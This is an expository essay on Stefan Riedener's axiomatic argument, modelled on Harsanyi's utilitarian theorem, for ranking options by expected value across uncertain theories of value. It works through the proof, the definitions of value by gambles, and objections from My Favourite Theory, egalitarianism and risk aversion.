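# Riedener's axiomatic argument for maximising expected value under uncertainty about what is good

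## Uncertainty about what is good, and the idea borrowed from Harsanyi

An axiology is a theory about which outcomes and prospects are better than others. Philosophers disagree widely about axiology, and someone who has read their arguments may well end up unsure which theory is true. This is axiological uncertainty, which differs from descriptive uncertainty about non-evaluative facts, such as what a pill will do. In *Uncertain Values* (2021), the philosopher Stefan Riedener argues that people facing axiological uncertainty should rank their options by average value across the theories, with each theory weighted by its probability. His mathematical argument is modelled on one that the economist John Harsanyi gave for utilitarianism.

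Riedener introduces the problem with a pair of cases. In the first, Martha has a mild headache, and Raphael has a pill that may be a painkiller or a lethal poison. The pill is in fact a painkiller, so giving it to Martha would have the better outcome. But giving it to her is a worse prospect, meaning that it is worse when judged by the probabilities of its possible results, because Raphael would be risking her life to relieve a headache.

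In the second case, Raphael knows that the pill can relieve either Martha's mild headache or the much greater pain of a donkey called Baldwin, but he is uncertain about value. It is better to help Martha on a speciesist axiology and Baldwin on a non-speciesist one. Even if the speciesist axiology is true, Raphael does not know that, so he risks doing something comparatively bad if he helps Martha.

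Riedener uses "value" for how good an option is in light of descriptive uncertainty alone, and "m-value" (short for meta-value) for how good it is in light of both descriptive and axiological uncertainty. So helping Martha is better, but it remains open which option is m-better. The same question comes up wherever a policy affects how many people will live, since philosophers disagree about whether a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small, flourishing one. Choosing to wait for an answer also has effects.

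### Is m-value worth caring about?

Some philosophers think nobody needs a ranking of this kind. Michael Smith wrote in 1994 that good people care directly about things like honesty and the well-being of their friends, and that caring only about doing what is right, whatever that turns out to be, is a fetish. Brian Weatherson used this idea to argue against basing decisions on moral uncertainty. A diner who believes that eating meat is probably fine, but orders the vegan meal because eating meat might be terrible, seems to care about morality in the abstract and not about animals. Weatherson finds it "perverse" to turn down the steak for that reason.

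Riedener answers that the charge could mean several things. If it means that the motive is itself bad, a defender of the averaging view can treat the same act done from two motives as two options and rank one lower. In any case, the view is a standard for ranking options, which nobody has to think about while choosing. If the charge means that an ideal person would lack the motive, that may be true, but the problem arises for people who are not ideal. The charge conflicts with Riedener's project only if it means that uncertain people, too, should follow whatever they care about directly. He objects that they are often torn between several such things, and that it would be odd to risk enormous harm just to avoid a certain motive. The point about harm is persuasive when the stakes are high, but it assumes that a chance of moral disaster should count for something, which Weatherson denies.

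Elizabeth Harman (2015) argues from blame that moral uncertainty is irrelevant to what people ought to do by their own lights. If it were relevant, she reasons, someone who was certain of a false moral theory and acted on it would be blameless. But a member of a Mafia family who is certain that loyalty requires killing innocents is to blame for killing them. Riedener rejects both premises. He thinks people can come to hold false moral beliefs through no fault of their own, most clearly on questions as hard as those of population ethics. And even if Harman is right about the Mafia member, a person who is trying to do good, and not merely to escape blame, still has to decide whether a small risk of doing something very bad is worse than a large risk of doing something slightly bad. This second reply seems stronger, since it does not depend on any theory of blame.

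### Expected Value Maximisation and its two questions

Riedener's answer to the question of m-value is Expected Value Maximisation, or EVM: one option is m-better than another exactly when its value, averaged over axiologies by their probabilities, is greater. For an option *a* and axiologies 1 to *n*, the average is

EV(*a*) = p₁V₁(*a*) + p₂V₂(*a*) + … + pₙVₙ(*a*)

Here pᵢ is the probability of axiology *i*, and Vᵢ(*a*) is the value of option *a* on that axiology. If the outcome of *a* is uncertain, Vᵢ(*a*) is the average value of its possible outcomes on axiology *i*, weighted by how probable each outcome is if axiology *i* is true. Option *a* is m-better than option *b* exactly when EV(*a*) is greater than EV(*b*).

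Riedener gives no numbers for Raphael's case, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the formula. Raphael's credence (his degree of belief, from 0 to 1) is 0.8 in the speciesist axiology and 0.2 in the other.

| Option | Value if speciesist (0.8) | Value if non-speciesist (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relieve Martha | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Relieve Baldwin | 1 | 10 | 2.8 |

Helping Baldwin is m-better, although Raphael is 80 per cent confident that it is worse. With these values, it is m-better whenever his credence in the non-speciesist axiology is above one ninth.

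If we divide both non-speciesist values by ten, they become 0.2 and 1. Helping Baldwin is still five times as good as helping Martha on that axiology, so the axiology itself has not changed. But the expected values are now 1.64 for Martha and 1.0 for Baldwin, so maximising expected value now favours helping Martha instead of Baldwin. The result depends on how large a unit of value on one theory is relative to a unit on the other, and it is hard to see what could settle that.

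This is part of what Riedener calls the question of meaning. EVM needs three kinds of number that ordinary talk doesn't supply. The first is ratios of value differences within a single axiology. Riedener says that if someone claims that saving Edward's life is 3.7 times as good as saving Charlotte's, we don't understand the claim until the speaker explains it, for instance by adding that saving ten people just like Edward would be exactly as good as saving thirty-seven just like Charlotte. The second is ratios between value differences in different axiologies, which several philosophers consider meaningless. The third is exact probabilities for axiologies. "The speciesist view is implausible" is clear enough, but "the speciesist view has a probability of 0.05" needs an explanation.

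Even with all the numbers in place, we would still need to ask whether EVM is true, since it has rivals. On My Favourite Theory, people should follow the axiology they find most probable, so Raphael should help Martha. Others might prefer to be cautious about moral value and give extra weight to avoiding the worst results. Riedener wants an argument against these views that does not rest on intuitions about cases.

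Both questions are the subject of Riedener's Oxford doctoral thesis of February 2015, *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*, which John Broome supervised, with Hilary Greaves as supervisor in the last period. At that time Riedener knew of fewer than a dozen publications on the general problem of normative uncertainty. An article in *Utilitas* (2019) set out his account of comparisons between theories, and Riedener (2020), in *Philosophical Studies*, presented the central theorem as an answer to the two questions. The open-access book came out in October 2021 and includes parts of both articles. Like the thesis, it moves from a basic theorem to the problem of comparing theories, then to the meaning of probabilities, and then to rankings with gaps in them. Some changes are only of vocabulary, such as "m-value" for the earlier "u-value", and Raphael and Martha for two characters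 called Red and Blue. But the book also adds a separate chapter on whether the argument's assumptions are plausible, and replaces the thesis's long discussion of "comparativism" and "absolutism" about comparisons between theories with a chapter defending constructivism, the account from the *Utilitas* article. The thesis's section on social choice theory, which included My Favourite Theory, has no counterpart in the book's contents. In the thesis, Riedener was willing to grant Harman's view of blame for the sake of argument and deny that it affected his own view, whereas in the book he attacks both of her premises directly.

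### From a ranking to numbers

In decision theory, a representation theorem is a proof that if a ranking of prospects obeys certain axioms, then we can assign numbers ("utilities") to outcomes so that one prospect ranks above another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The standard axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) explains the theory using fruit, which can also illustrate the axioms. Suppose a person likes bananas best, then strawberries, then apples, and coconuts least.

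- Transitivity: when prospect A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, A must also be at least as good as C. Someone who ranks bananas above strawberries and strawberries above apples must rank bananas above apples.
- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other. Our fruit lover must have a view on a certain strawberry against a coin toss between a banana and a coconut, even if the view is that they are equally good.
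- Independence: if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of some third prospect into both leaves the order as it was. Strawberries beat apples, so a coin toss between a strawberry and a coconut beats a coin toss between an apple and a coconut.
- Continuity: if a first prospect is better than a second and the second better than a third, then some gamble between the first and the third is better than the second, and some other such gamble is worse. A 99.9 per cent chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise, might beat a certain strawberry, and a 0.1 per cent chance might not. The axiom looks more demanding if death takes the place of the coconut, because it then implies that some small enough risk of death is worth taking for a banana.

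The numbers come from gambles. We give the coconut utility 0 and the banana utility 1. The utility of a strawberry is then the probability *s* at which the person is indifferent between a certain strawberry and a gamble that yields a banana with probability *s* and a coconut otherwise. Continuity is the main axiom guaranteeing that such a probability exists. If it is 0.7 for strawberries and 0.3 for apples, we can work out the utility of a coin toss between a strawberry and an apple. Independence lets us replace each fruit with the gamble that is equally good, which gives a single gamble with a 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5 chance of a banana. The utility of the coin toss is therefore 0.5, which is also its expected utility. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as it is with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the ratios between differences in utility are the same on every such scale.

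This result is purely mathematical. It bears on how people should choose only if utilities measure something of interest, such as how much the person values each outcome, and preferences ought to obey the axioms. Riedener makes the same two assumptions, but replaces a person's preferences with the facts about which options are m-better than which.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The closest precedent is a theorem about society. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered a ranking of prospects for each member of a society and a further ranking for the society as a whole. Suppose that all of these rankings obey the axioms of expected utility. Suppose also that a Pareto condition links them: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is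 better overall. Then social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Harsanyi himself used a weaker condition, that prospects equally good for everyone are equally good overall. This condition alone does not guarantee that the weights are positive.

It may seem surprising that a sum should come out of assumptions that never mention adding. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show where it comes from with two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas best and coconuts least. On the social scale, two coconuts have utility 0 and two bananas have utility 1. Compare two coin tosses. With the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. With the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple either way, and Bob has an even chance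 of a strawberry either way. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto condition they are equally good overall. Their expected social utilities must therefore match:

½U(apple, strawberry) + ½ · 0 = ½U(apple, coconut) + ½U(coconut, strawberry)

Doubling both sides shows that the utility of the joint outcome is the sum of the utilities of two other outcomes, one in which only Ann gets something better than a coconut and one in which only Bob does. As long as Bob gets a coconut, the social ranking must match Ann's, so the utility of the first outcome is Ann's own utility for an apple times a weight. This weight is the social utility of giving her a banana and Bob a coconut. The same reasoning applies to Bob. If Ann's utility for an apple is 0.8 and her weight 0.4, and Bob's utility for a strawberry is 0.5 and his weight 0.6, the joint outcome has a social utility of 0.32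 + 0.30 = 0.62. The proof assumes that any fruit for Ann can be combined with any fruit for Bob, which Harsanyi stated explicitly only in 1992.

Utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. To get there from a weighted sum of utilities, everyone's well-being has to count equally, and equal increases in well-being have to add equal amounts of utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk secure the first requirement with a principle of impartiality, on which an outcome gets neither better nor worse if people in it swap their levels of well-being. The second requirement is more contested. Suppose that utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with none have about 3.2. The equal outcome would be better according to the theorem, though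 total well-being is the same in both. The economist Amartya Sen raised this difference between utility and well-being as an objection, and, as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount, he considered Harsanyi's theorems hardly relevant to social ethics.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi. She suggests that before decision theory, talk of "amounts" of well-being did not single out any one quantity, so Harsanyi was entitled to fix its meaning using gambles and then ask whether utilitarianism, so understood, is true. If she is right, Sen's complaint is only about the meaning of words. The dispute matters for Riedener's argument because he also uses gambles to fix what amounts of value are.

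Riedener's argument replaces the people in Harsanyi's with axiologies, the social ranking with the ranking by m-value, and utilitarianism with EVM. Harsanyi's theorem lets one infer comparisons between people from the social ranking, and Riedener hopes to infer comparisons between theories from the facts about m-value. The parallel is weakest when it comes to the weights. Impartiality gives a reason to count people equally, but nobody thinks that all axiologies are equally probable, so the weight of an axiology has to reflect its probability as well as the scale of its values. Probability and scale are hard to tell apart, because a credence of 0.2 in a theory on which helping Baldwin is worth 10 adds 2 to the expected value of helping him, and so does a credence of 0.02 in a theory on which it is worth 100.

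## The theorem and its proof

In his basic theorem, Riedener takes the probabilities of the theories as given and leaves their meaning for later. This makes it easier to keep probability and scale apart. The task is then to derive the scale from facts about which prospects are m-better than which others.

### Theories as states of the world

The mathematics comes from state-dependent utility theory, a branch of decision theory that grew out of a difficulty in the work of the statistician Leonard Savage. In Savage's 1954 framework, an act leads to some outcome in each possible state of the world, and the agent does not know which state is actual. Suppose you are choosing between a hike and an afternoon of reading, and it may rain. Savage attached utility to outcomes alone, so hiking in the rain and hiking in the sun have to be different outcomes. But his theorem also requires preferences about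 acts that lead to any outcome in any state, including one that leads to a hike in the rain when the sun is shining. State-dependent utility theory avoids this by taking the outcomes to be just "hiking" and "reading" and letting the utility of each depend on the weather.

Uncertainty about axiology has the same structure, with axiologies in place of the weather. Relieving Baldwin's pain is the same event whichever axiology is true, but how good it is depends on the axiology. So Riedener assigns utilities to pairs of an axiology and an outcome.

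The framework has a finite list of axiologies, numbered 1 to *n*, and a finite set of outcomes, which contain no evaluative facts and no remaining uncertainty. There are two kinds of prospect:

- A simple prospect *a* gives each outcome *x* a probability *a*(*x*). Each axiology is a ranking of simple prospects.
- A full prospect *A* gives each pair a probability *A*(*i*, *x*), which is the probability that theory *i* is true and *x* results. The m-value ranking is a ranking of full prospects.

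If two theories are equally probable and, on either, it is equally likely that a person will suffer or that an animal will, then each of the four pairs of theory and outcome has probability ¼. The probability pᵢ of theory *i* in a full prospect *A* is the sum of *A*(*i*, *x*) over all outcomes *x*. Dividing each *A*(*i*, *x*) by pᵢ gives a simple prospect, Aᵢ, which contains the probabilities of the outcomes if theory *i* is true. In the Pareto Condition, how good a full prospect is on theory *i* means how good Aᵢ is on that theory.

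Some full prospects are strange, such as one in which Martha gets relief if the speciesist axiology is true and Baldwin gets it if the other one is true. No ordinary act has this result, but Riedener imagines a demon who knows the true axiology and builds a button that would. The ranking also covers pairs of prospects that nobody could choose between, such as relieving Martha when the speciesist axiology is certainly true and relieving her when it is certainly false. Riedener thinks a theory of m-value should apply to such cases because they are conceivable.

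### What the theorem says

Suppose that every axiology satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The Basic Representation Theorem says that if the m-value ranking also satisfies them, and satisfies the Pareto Condition, then there is a function *u* that gives every pair a number *u*(*i*, *x*) such that:

(1) *A* is at least as m-good as *B* exactly when Σ *A*(*i*, *x*)*u*(*i*, *x*) ≥ Σ *B*(*i*, *x*)*u*(*i*, *x*), adding over all pairs; and

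(2) *a* is at least as good as *b* on theory *i* exactly when Σ *a*(*x*)*u*(*i*, *x*) ≥ Σ *b*(*x*)*u*(*i*, *x*), where both sums are over all outcomes *x*.

This function is unique up to positive affine transformation, meaning that another function *v* also satisfies the theorem exactly when *v*(*i*, *x*) = *s* · *u*(*i*, *x*) + *t* for some positive number *s* and some number *t*. The same *s* and *t* apply to every theory, so we cannot rescale one theory's values without rescaling the others by the same factor.

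### The proof

The first step is to treat each pair as a single prize, which makes a full prospect a lottery over prizes. Since the m-value ranking satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, the standard theorem then gives a function *u* that satisfies (1) and has the required uniqueness. Riedener takes this step from the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, who published it in 1980. Nothing yet connects *u* with the axiologies. (1) alone would allow *u*(*i*, *x*) to be highest for the outcomes that are worst on theory *i*.

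The Pareto Condition connects each theory's ranking of simple prospects to the m-goodness ranking of full prospects. For any simple prospect *a*, let ⟨*i*, *a*⟩ be the full prospect in which theory *i* is certain and the outcomes have the same probabilities as in *a*. Since only theory *i* has positive probability in such prospects, the condition implies that if *a* and *b* are equally good on theory *i*, then ⟨*i*, *a*⟩ and ⟨*i*, *b*⟩ are equally m-good, and if *a* is better on theory *i*, then ⟨*i*, *a*⟩ is m-better. Theory *i* is complete, so the only other case is that *b* is better, and then ⟨*i*, *b*⟩ is m-better. Hence *a* is at least as good as *b* on theory *i* exactly when ⟨*i*, *a*⟩ is at least as m-good as ⟨*i*, *b*⟩.

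Finally, we put ⟨*i*, *a*⟩ and ⟨*i*, *b*⟩ into (1). All other theories have probability zero, so their terms vanish, leaving the inequality in (2). Uniqueness still holds, because any function that satisfies both conditions satisfies (1), and rescaling *u* with a single *s* and *t* preserves both conditions. Riedener's own proof, in the appendix to his book, is slightly longer. He first derives a separate utility function for each axiology, and then shows that *u*(*i*, ·), the part of *u* that concerns theory *i*, is a rescaling of that theory's function.

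The proof used the Pareto Condition only where one theory is certain. Given the axioms on m-value, this special case already implies the rest. The sum in (1) is equal to

p₁U₁(A₁) + p₂U₂(A₂) + … + pₙUₙ(Aₙ)

where Uᵢ(Aᵢ) is the expected utility of Aᵢ, calculated with the numbers for theory *i*. Take two full prospects, *A* and *B*, with the same probabilities for the theories. If they are equally good on every theory with positive probability, then by (2) each term for *A* equals the matching term for *B*, so the sums are equal and the prospects are equally m-good. If *A* is at least as good on all of these theories and better on one, then one term is larger and none is smaller, so *A* is m-better. That is the full Pareto Condition.

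So the Pareto Condition adds very little to the axioms, only that m-value agrees with a theory when you are certain of it. The result depends mostly on the axioms, especially Independence, which here covers mixtures of prospects in which different theories are true. My Favourite Theory, for example, agrees with any theory you are certain of. But it treats two options as equally m-good when they tie on the most probable theory, even if one is better on another theory. This violates the Pareto Condition, so My Favourite Theory must also violate at least one of the four axioms.

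If the m-value ranking satisfies the axioms, the theories must also satisfy them. A mixture of *a* and *b* on theory *i* corresponds to a mixture of ⟨*i*, *a*⟩ and ⟨*i*, *b*⟩, so if a complete axiology violated Independence, the m-value ranking would violate it too. Riedener therefore offers the theorem only for axiologies that satisfy the axioms.

### Two theories and two outcomes

Raphael's choice between Martha and Baldwin gives four pairs of an axiology and an outcome. Suppose that the best pair is the non-speciesist axiology with relief for Baldwin, and the worst is the speciesist axiology with relief for Baldwin. We give these utilities 1 and 0. Helping Baldwin is then a gamble between the two, and the chance of the better result is Raphael's credence in the non-speciesist axiology.

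Now suppose that relieving Martha is equally m-good whichever theory is true, and as m-good as helping Baldwin when that credence is one ninth. Both of Martha's pairs then have a utility of 1/9. If we multiply every utility by 9 and add 1, we get the values that the earlier table assumed.

| Theory and outcome | Utility from 0 to 1 | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Speciesist, Martha relieved | 1/9 | 2 |
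| Speciesist, Baldwin relieved | 0 | 1 |
| Non-speciesist, Martha relieved | 1/9 | 2 |
| Non-speciesist, Baldwin relieved | 1 | 10 |

With a credence of 0.2 in the non-speciesist axiology, the expected utility is about 0.11 for helping Martha and 0.2 for helping Baldwin. After rescaling, these become 2.0 and 2.8, as before.

With only two outcomes, each axiology settles which outcome is better but not by how much. The break-even credence of one ninth makes the difference between the outcomes eight times as large on the non-speciesist axiology as on the speciesist one. Dividing the non-speciesist values by ten, which earlier reversed the verdict, would raise the break-even credence to five ninths. So the question of which scale is right becomes the question of how confident Raphael would have to be in the non-speciesist axiology for helping Baldwin to be as m-good as helping Martha.

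### From utilities to values

So far, *u* is only a set of numbers that describes some rankings. To get to EVM, Riedener adds two definitions, the prospect-explications. An explication, in his sense, is a useful definition that we choose for an unclear notion, and it isn't meant to capture what people meant all along.

The first definition concerns value within a theory. Suppose the expectation of some function ranks simple prospects as theory *i* does, and the function is unique up to positive affine transformation. Then ratios between differences in that function are ratios between differences in value on theory *i*. The second definition concerns value across theories. Suppose a function *u*(*i*, *x*), also unique up to positive affine transformation, satisfies (1), and its part for each theory measures value on that theory as the first definition requires. Then ratios between differences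 in *u* are ratios between differences in value, even when the four values compared come from four different theories. In Raphael's case, saying that the difference is eight times as large on one axiology as on the other just means that the break-even credence is one ninth.

The Basic Representation Theorem guarantees that such a function exists if the axioms and the Pareto Condition hold. We can therefore replace *u*(*i*, *x*) with Vᵢ(*x*), the value of *x* on theory *i*, which gives the Expected Value Theorem: *A* is at least as m-good as *B* exactly when

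Σ *A*(*i*, *x*)Vᵢ(*x*) ≥ Σ *B*(*i*, *x*)Vᵢ(*x*)

If we group the terms by theory, each side becomes the average p₁V₁ + … + pₙVₙ from the definition of EVM. EVM follows only if m-value meets the theorem's conditions.

Defining amounts of value by gambles lets us compare theories by considering uncertainty between them, which people actually face. Within one theory, we could instead say that two differences in value are the same size if they count equally towards the goodness of history when they occur at different times. But to compare theories this way, we would have to imagine one axiology being true in one century and another in the next, and ask how good that history was as a whole. Riedener doubts that there are facts about this.

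Riedener also keeps the second definition weak. In the thesis, he considers a simpler version, on which any function that satisfies (1) measures value across theories. That version would rule out by definition the view that one option is m-better than another when its expected *disvalue* is greater. The view is absurd, but he wants a substantive condition to exclude it, and the Pareto Condition does.

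### How far the parallel with Harsanyi goes

The theorem resembles Harsanyi's in structure, but the step to a sum is much easier here. Ann and Bob both exist in every outcome, so Harsanyi has to prove that what Ann gets contributes separately from what Bob gets. Rival axiologies cannot be true together, so the pairs exclude one another, and expected utility theory adds across them from the start. The assumption that any fruit for Ann can go with any fruit for Bob also has a counterpart in prospects like the demon's button.

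Harsanyi's theorem can at most determine how differences in utility compare between people, because adding a constant to all of Ann's utilities raises the social utility of every prospect by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. In Riedener's framework, the ranking also determines how levels of value compare between theories, and so whether a given outcome would be better if one theory were true than if another were. This is because the probability of a theory can vary from one prospect to another. If we add 5 to every value on the non-speciesist axiology, prospects in which it is certain gain 5 and those in which it is certainly false gain nothing, so the m-value ranking changes.

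Riedener says we get these comparisons of levels "for free", but they depend on m-value facts about prospects that nobody could choose between. He makes some of these facts plausible. For example, if benefiting an animal is better on one theory than on another, it seems natural that doing so is m-better when the first theory is certain than when the second is. It is harder to believe that there is an exact fact of this kind for every pair. This matters little in practice, because Raphael's credences are the same whichever option he takes, and the added constant would raise the value of both options equally.

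### Does utility measure value?

The economist John Weymark developed Sen's objection that Harsanyi's utilities need not measure welfare. Other numbers, combined by a different rule, can represent the same ranking of gambles. The ranking does not determine which numbers are amounts of welfare, so a theorem about rankings does not show that social good is a sum of welfare.

Riedener gives an example that raises the same problem for value. On one axiology, the best prospect is the one with the greatest expected *square root* of value. The example involves three prospects that depend on a coin toss.

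| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if heads | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Value if tails | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Prospect *b* improves on *a* by one unit in one outcome, and *c* improves on *a* by three. The expected square root is 1 for both *b* and *c*, so they are equally good on this axiology, and the one-unit and three-unit differences count the same.

The ranking satisfies the axioms, but the first prospect-explication rules out this description of it. By Riedener's definition, the outcomes with "values" of 0, 1 and 4 have values of 0, 1 and 2, so both improvements are the same size. If someone insists that the original numbers are the true ones, Riedener asks what those numbers mean. He asks the same of someone who says that each extra £100 is equally valuable to them, but who would always take a certain sum over an even chance of double that sum or nothing.

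Riedener allows that comparing numbers of lives can explain the claim that saving Edward is 3.7 times as good as saving Charlotte. Now suppose that, on the same axiology, saving Charlotte for certain is exactly as good as a 50 per cent chance of saving Edward. The prospect-explication then implies that saving Edward is only twice as good. Both explanations are intelligible, but they give different ratios. A defender of the first could accept the whole theorem and still deny that it is about expected value as they understand it.

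Another possible answer is that we simply understand claims that one difference in value is larger than another. The economist Kaushik Basu showed in 1983 that, if there are enough outcomes, a complete ordering of such differences fixes all their ratios. Riedener replies that we do not grasp these claims in cases like the one about money, and that in any event our grasp does not extend to comparing differences on two separate theories. The second reply is more convincing. People may well have other ways to measure value within a theory, and if so, the theorem supports EVM in only one sense of "value". It is much less clear what other measure they could use to compare value between theories.

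### The charge of circularity

If comparisons between theories are defined by facts about m-value, EVM may seem true by definition. Sepielli (2009), in *What to do when you don't know what to do*, objected that this kind of definition "simply assumes the rationality of maximizing" expected value, which needs its own argument.

Riedener replies by splitting the second explication into two assumptions. The first is that if a suitable function *u* exists, then the theories are comparable in some way, though it leaves open how. This seems harmless, since the theories then weigh against each other in exactly one way. If Vᵢ is the true value function of theory *i*, it follows that

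*u*(*i*, *x*) = sᵢVᵢ(*x*) + tᵢ

for some positive number sᵢ and some number tᵢ. The only way for EVM to fail now is for some theories to have constantly more weight than others, over and above their probabilities. The second assumption excludes this by setting every sᵢ to the same number, and likewise every tᵢ. It does not exclude aversion to risk or My Favourite Theory. The axioms do that, and people can dispute the axioms without disputing any definition.

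EVM still has real content under this definition, as adding another outcome shows. Suppose that Raphael could instead relieve a second donkey in far worse pain. On the non-speciesist axiology, this would improve on relieving Martha by three times as much as relieving Baldwin would. On the speciesist one, it would be just as good as relieving Baldwin. If relieving Baldwin breaks even with relieving Martha at a credence of one ninth in the non-speciesist axiology, EVM implies that relieving the second donkey breaks even at one twenty-fifth. Someone averse to risk across theories could agree about Baldwin but require a higher credence for the second donkey. The argument is not circular, because the definition does not settle whether they or EVM is right about the second donkey.

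The reply is limited, however, because the equation above assumes that *u*(*i*, ·) already measures value on theory *i*, as the first explication stipulates. Someone who measures value by numbers of lives, and gets different ratios, will say that the definitions rule out more than unequal weights.

The other limit is that unequal weights can matter a great deal. Suppose Raphael thinks that the difference between his options is eight times as large on the non-speciesist axiology, but that the speciesist one should have ten times the weight. His break-even credence is then five ninths, the same as if he had divided the non-speciesist values by ten and weighted the theories equally. On Riedener's definition these are two descriptions of one view. That is reasonable if we have no independent idea of how values compare between theories, but if we do have one, the definition settles by stipulation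 a question that could decide whether Martha or Baldwin gets the pill. And since the scale comes from m-value, Raphael needs to get a first break-even credence from somewhere other than EVM before he can use EVM to work out what follows from it.

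## Are the axioms true of value under uncertainty?

Anyone who accepts Riedener's definitions but rejects EVM has to reject one of the theorem's conditions. Philosophers and economists dispute every one of these conditions in other contexts, so Riedener doesn't claim to defend them conclusively. He mostly asks whether the familiar objections are as strong for theories of value as they are for people's interests or for ordinary risks.

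### My Favourite Theory and the Pareto Condition

My Favourite Theory has the advantage that it needs no comparisons of value between theories. Edward Gracely, who thought such comparisons meaningless, defended it in 1996 as an approach to moral uncertainty.

Following only the most probable theory violates the Pareto Condition when options tie on that theory. Suppose you have a credence of 0.6 in theory 1, on which options B and C are equally good, and 0.4 in theory 2, on which B is better. Following theory 1 alone ranks B and C equally, while the Pareto Condition ranks B higher. *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2014) gives an example in which Jane is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy just as much. She is fairly confident that animal welfare has no moral value, which would make the meals equally good, but she also finds it plausible that it matters.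 It seems clear that she should order the risotto, since it is better on one view and worse on neither.

My Favourite Theory violates Independence too. If you were certain of theory 2, My Favourite Theory would imply that B is m-better than C. If we mix both with the same 60 per cent chance that theory 1 is true and some third outcome results, Independence requires the mixture with B to still be m-better. But theory 1 is now the most probable theory, and both mixtures give the same outcome if it is true, so My Favourite Theory implies that they are equally m-good.

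In 2014, Johan Gustafsson and Tom Olle Torpman suggested a repair that lets less probable theories break ties, which makes B m-better than C, as it should be. Riedener's theorem implies that no such repair can satisfy all the conditions. To see why, suppose a third option, A, is better than both B and C on theory 1, so the repaired view ranks A first, B second and C third. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be m-worse than B. But on theory 1, any such gamble is better than B, however small the chance of A, so the repaired view ranks it above B. A defender could give up Continuity, but then the smallest difference on a theory with a credence of 0.6 outweighs any difference, however large, on a theory with a credence of 0.4.

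Another of MacAskill's cases counts against following any single theory. A doctor, Susan, has enough of a drug to cure either Greg, a human patient, or two chimpanzees. If she splits it, Greg will be almost cured and the chimpanzees half cured. She thinks chimpanzees' welfare is equally likely to have no value or the same value as human welfare. MacAskill assigns a value of 100 to a full cure for anyone whose welfare counts, so splitting the drug is worth 99 on the first view and 199 on the second.

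| Option | Chimpanzees don't count (0.5) | Chimpanzees count equally (0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure Greg | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Split the drug | 99 | 199 | 149 |
| Cure the chimpanzees | 0 | 200 | 100 |

Splitting the drug is best on neither view, yet anything else seems reckless. MacAskill concludes that people should treat uncertainty about norms as they treat uncertainty about facts, and maximise expected "choice-worthiness", a measure of how an option ranks when all relevant considerations are taken into account. He and Toby Ord later defended expectational reasoning in a 2020 article, which Riedener cites as a separate line of argument. MacAskill's conclusion is broader than Riedener's because it covers theories about what people ought to do as well as theories of value. But the case of Susan doesn't single out expected value, since someone who maximised the average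 square root of value, and so gave extra weight to avoiding low values, would also split the drug. Riedener's axioms are meant to exclude that view too.

Other rivals don't use numbers. Alexander Guerrero proposed in 2007 that if you know you don't know whether something has moral value, it is blameworthy to destroy it unless you believe something of substantial moral significance compels you to. A ranking based on this principle might often agree with EVM, but if it ever differs, its defenders have to give up at least one of the theorem's conditions.

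### An egalitarian objection

The Pareto Condition applies to prospects rather than final outcomes, and the corresponding condition for people is controversial. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argued against it in 2013. Suppose we can either give Antonio and Leonore 20 units of good each, or toss a coin that gives one of them 31 and the other 10. The coin toss has an expected value of 20.5 for each of them, so a Pareto condition for people implies that the toss is better. But egalitarians think that 20 each is better than 31 for one and 10 for the other, so they would prefer the equal distribution if they knew how the coin would land, whichever way that was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that egalitarians should also prefer it when they don't know.

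In the parallel case, two equally probable axiologies replace the two people. The argument needs the premise that an option worth 20 on both axiologies is m-better than an option worth 31 on one and 10 on the other. Riedener can't find a good reason to believe this. Unequal shares can be unfair to people but not to axiologies, because nobody owes an axiology anything. The remaining motive for preferring the equal option is risk aversion, which he divides into two kinds.

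The first takes the square root of an option's expected value on each theory, then averages the results. This satisfies the Pareto Condition, because a higher expected value on any theory always raises the average. The second takes the square root of each final outcome's value before averaging. This does violate the Pareto Condition, but oddly, for people who are certain of one theory, it ranks a sure 20 above an even chance of 10 or 31 (about 4.47 against 4.37), even though the gamble is better on that theory. Riedener finds this very implausible, which seems right.

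His reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Some people rank an option worth 20 on both theories above one worth 31 on one theory and 10 on the other, whichever theory assigns the 31. They still have to reject either the Pareto Condition or the inference from "better if heads and better if tails" to "better". People with the first kind of risk aversion reject that inference, which is closely related to Independence.

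### Aversion to risk across theories

Riedener's example against the first kind of risk aversion has two outcomes, *x* and *y*, and two equally probable theories.

| | *x* for certain | *y* for certain | Coin toss between *x* and *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value on theory 1 | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Expected value on theory 2 | 31 | 0 | 15.5 |
| Average | 15.5 | 15 | 15.25 |
| Average square root | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

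The risk-averse view puts *x* slightly above *y* but the coin toss well above both, which violates Independence. If the coin lands heads, the toss gives you *x*, the same as choosing *x* outright, and if it lands tails, you get *y*, which is m-worse than *x* on the same view.

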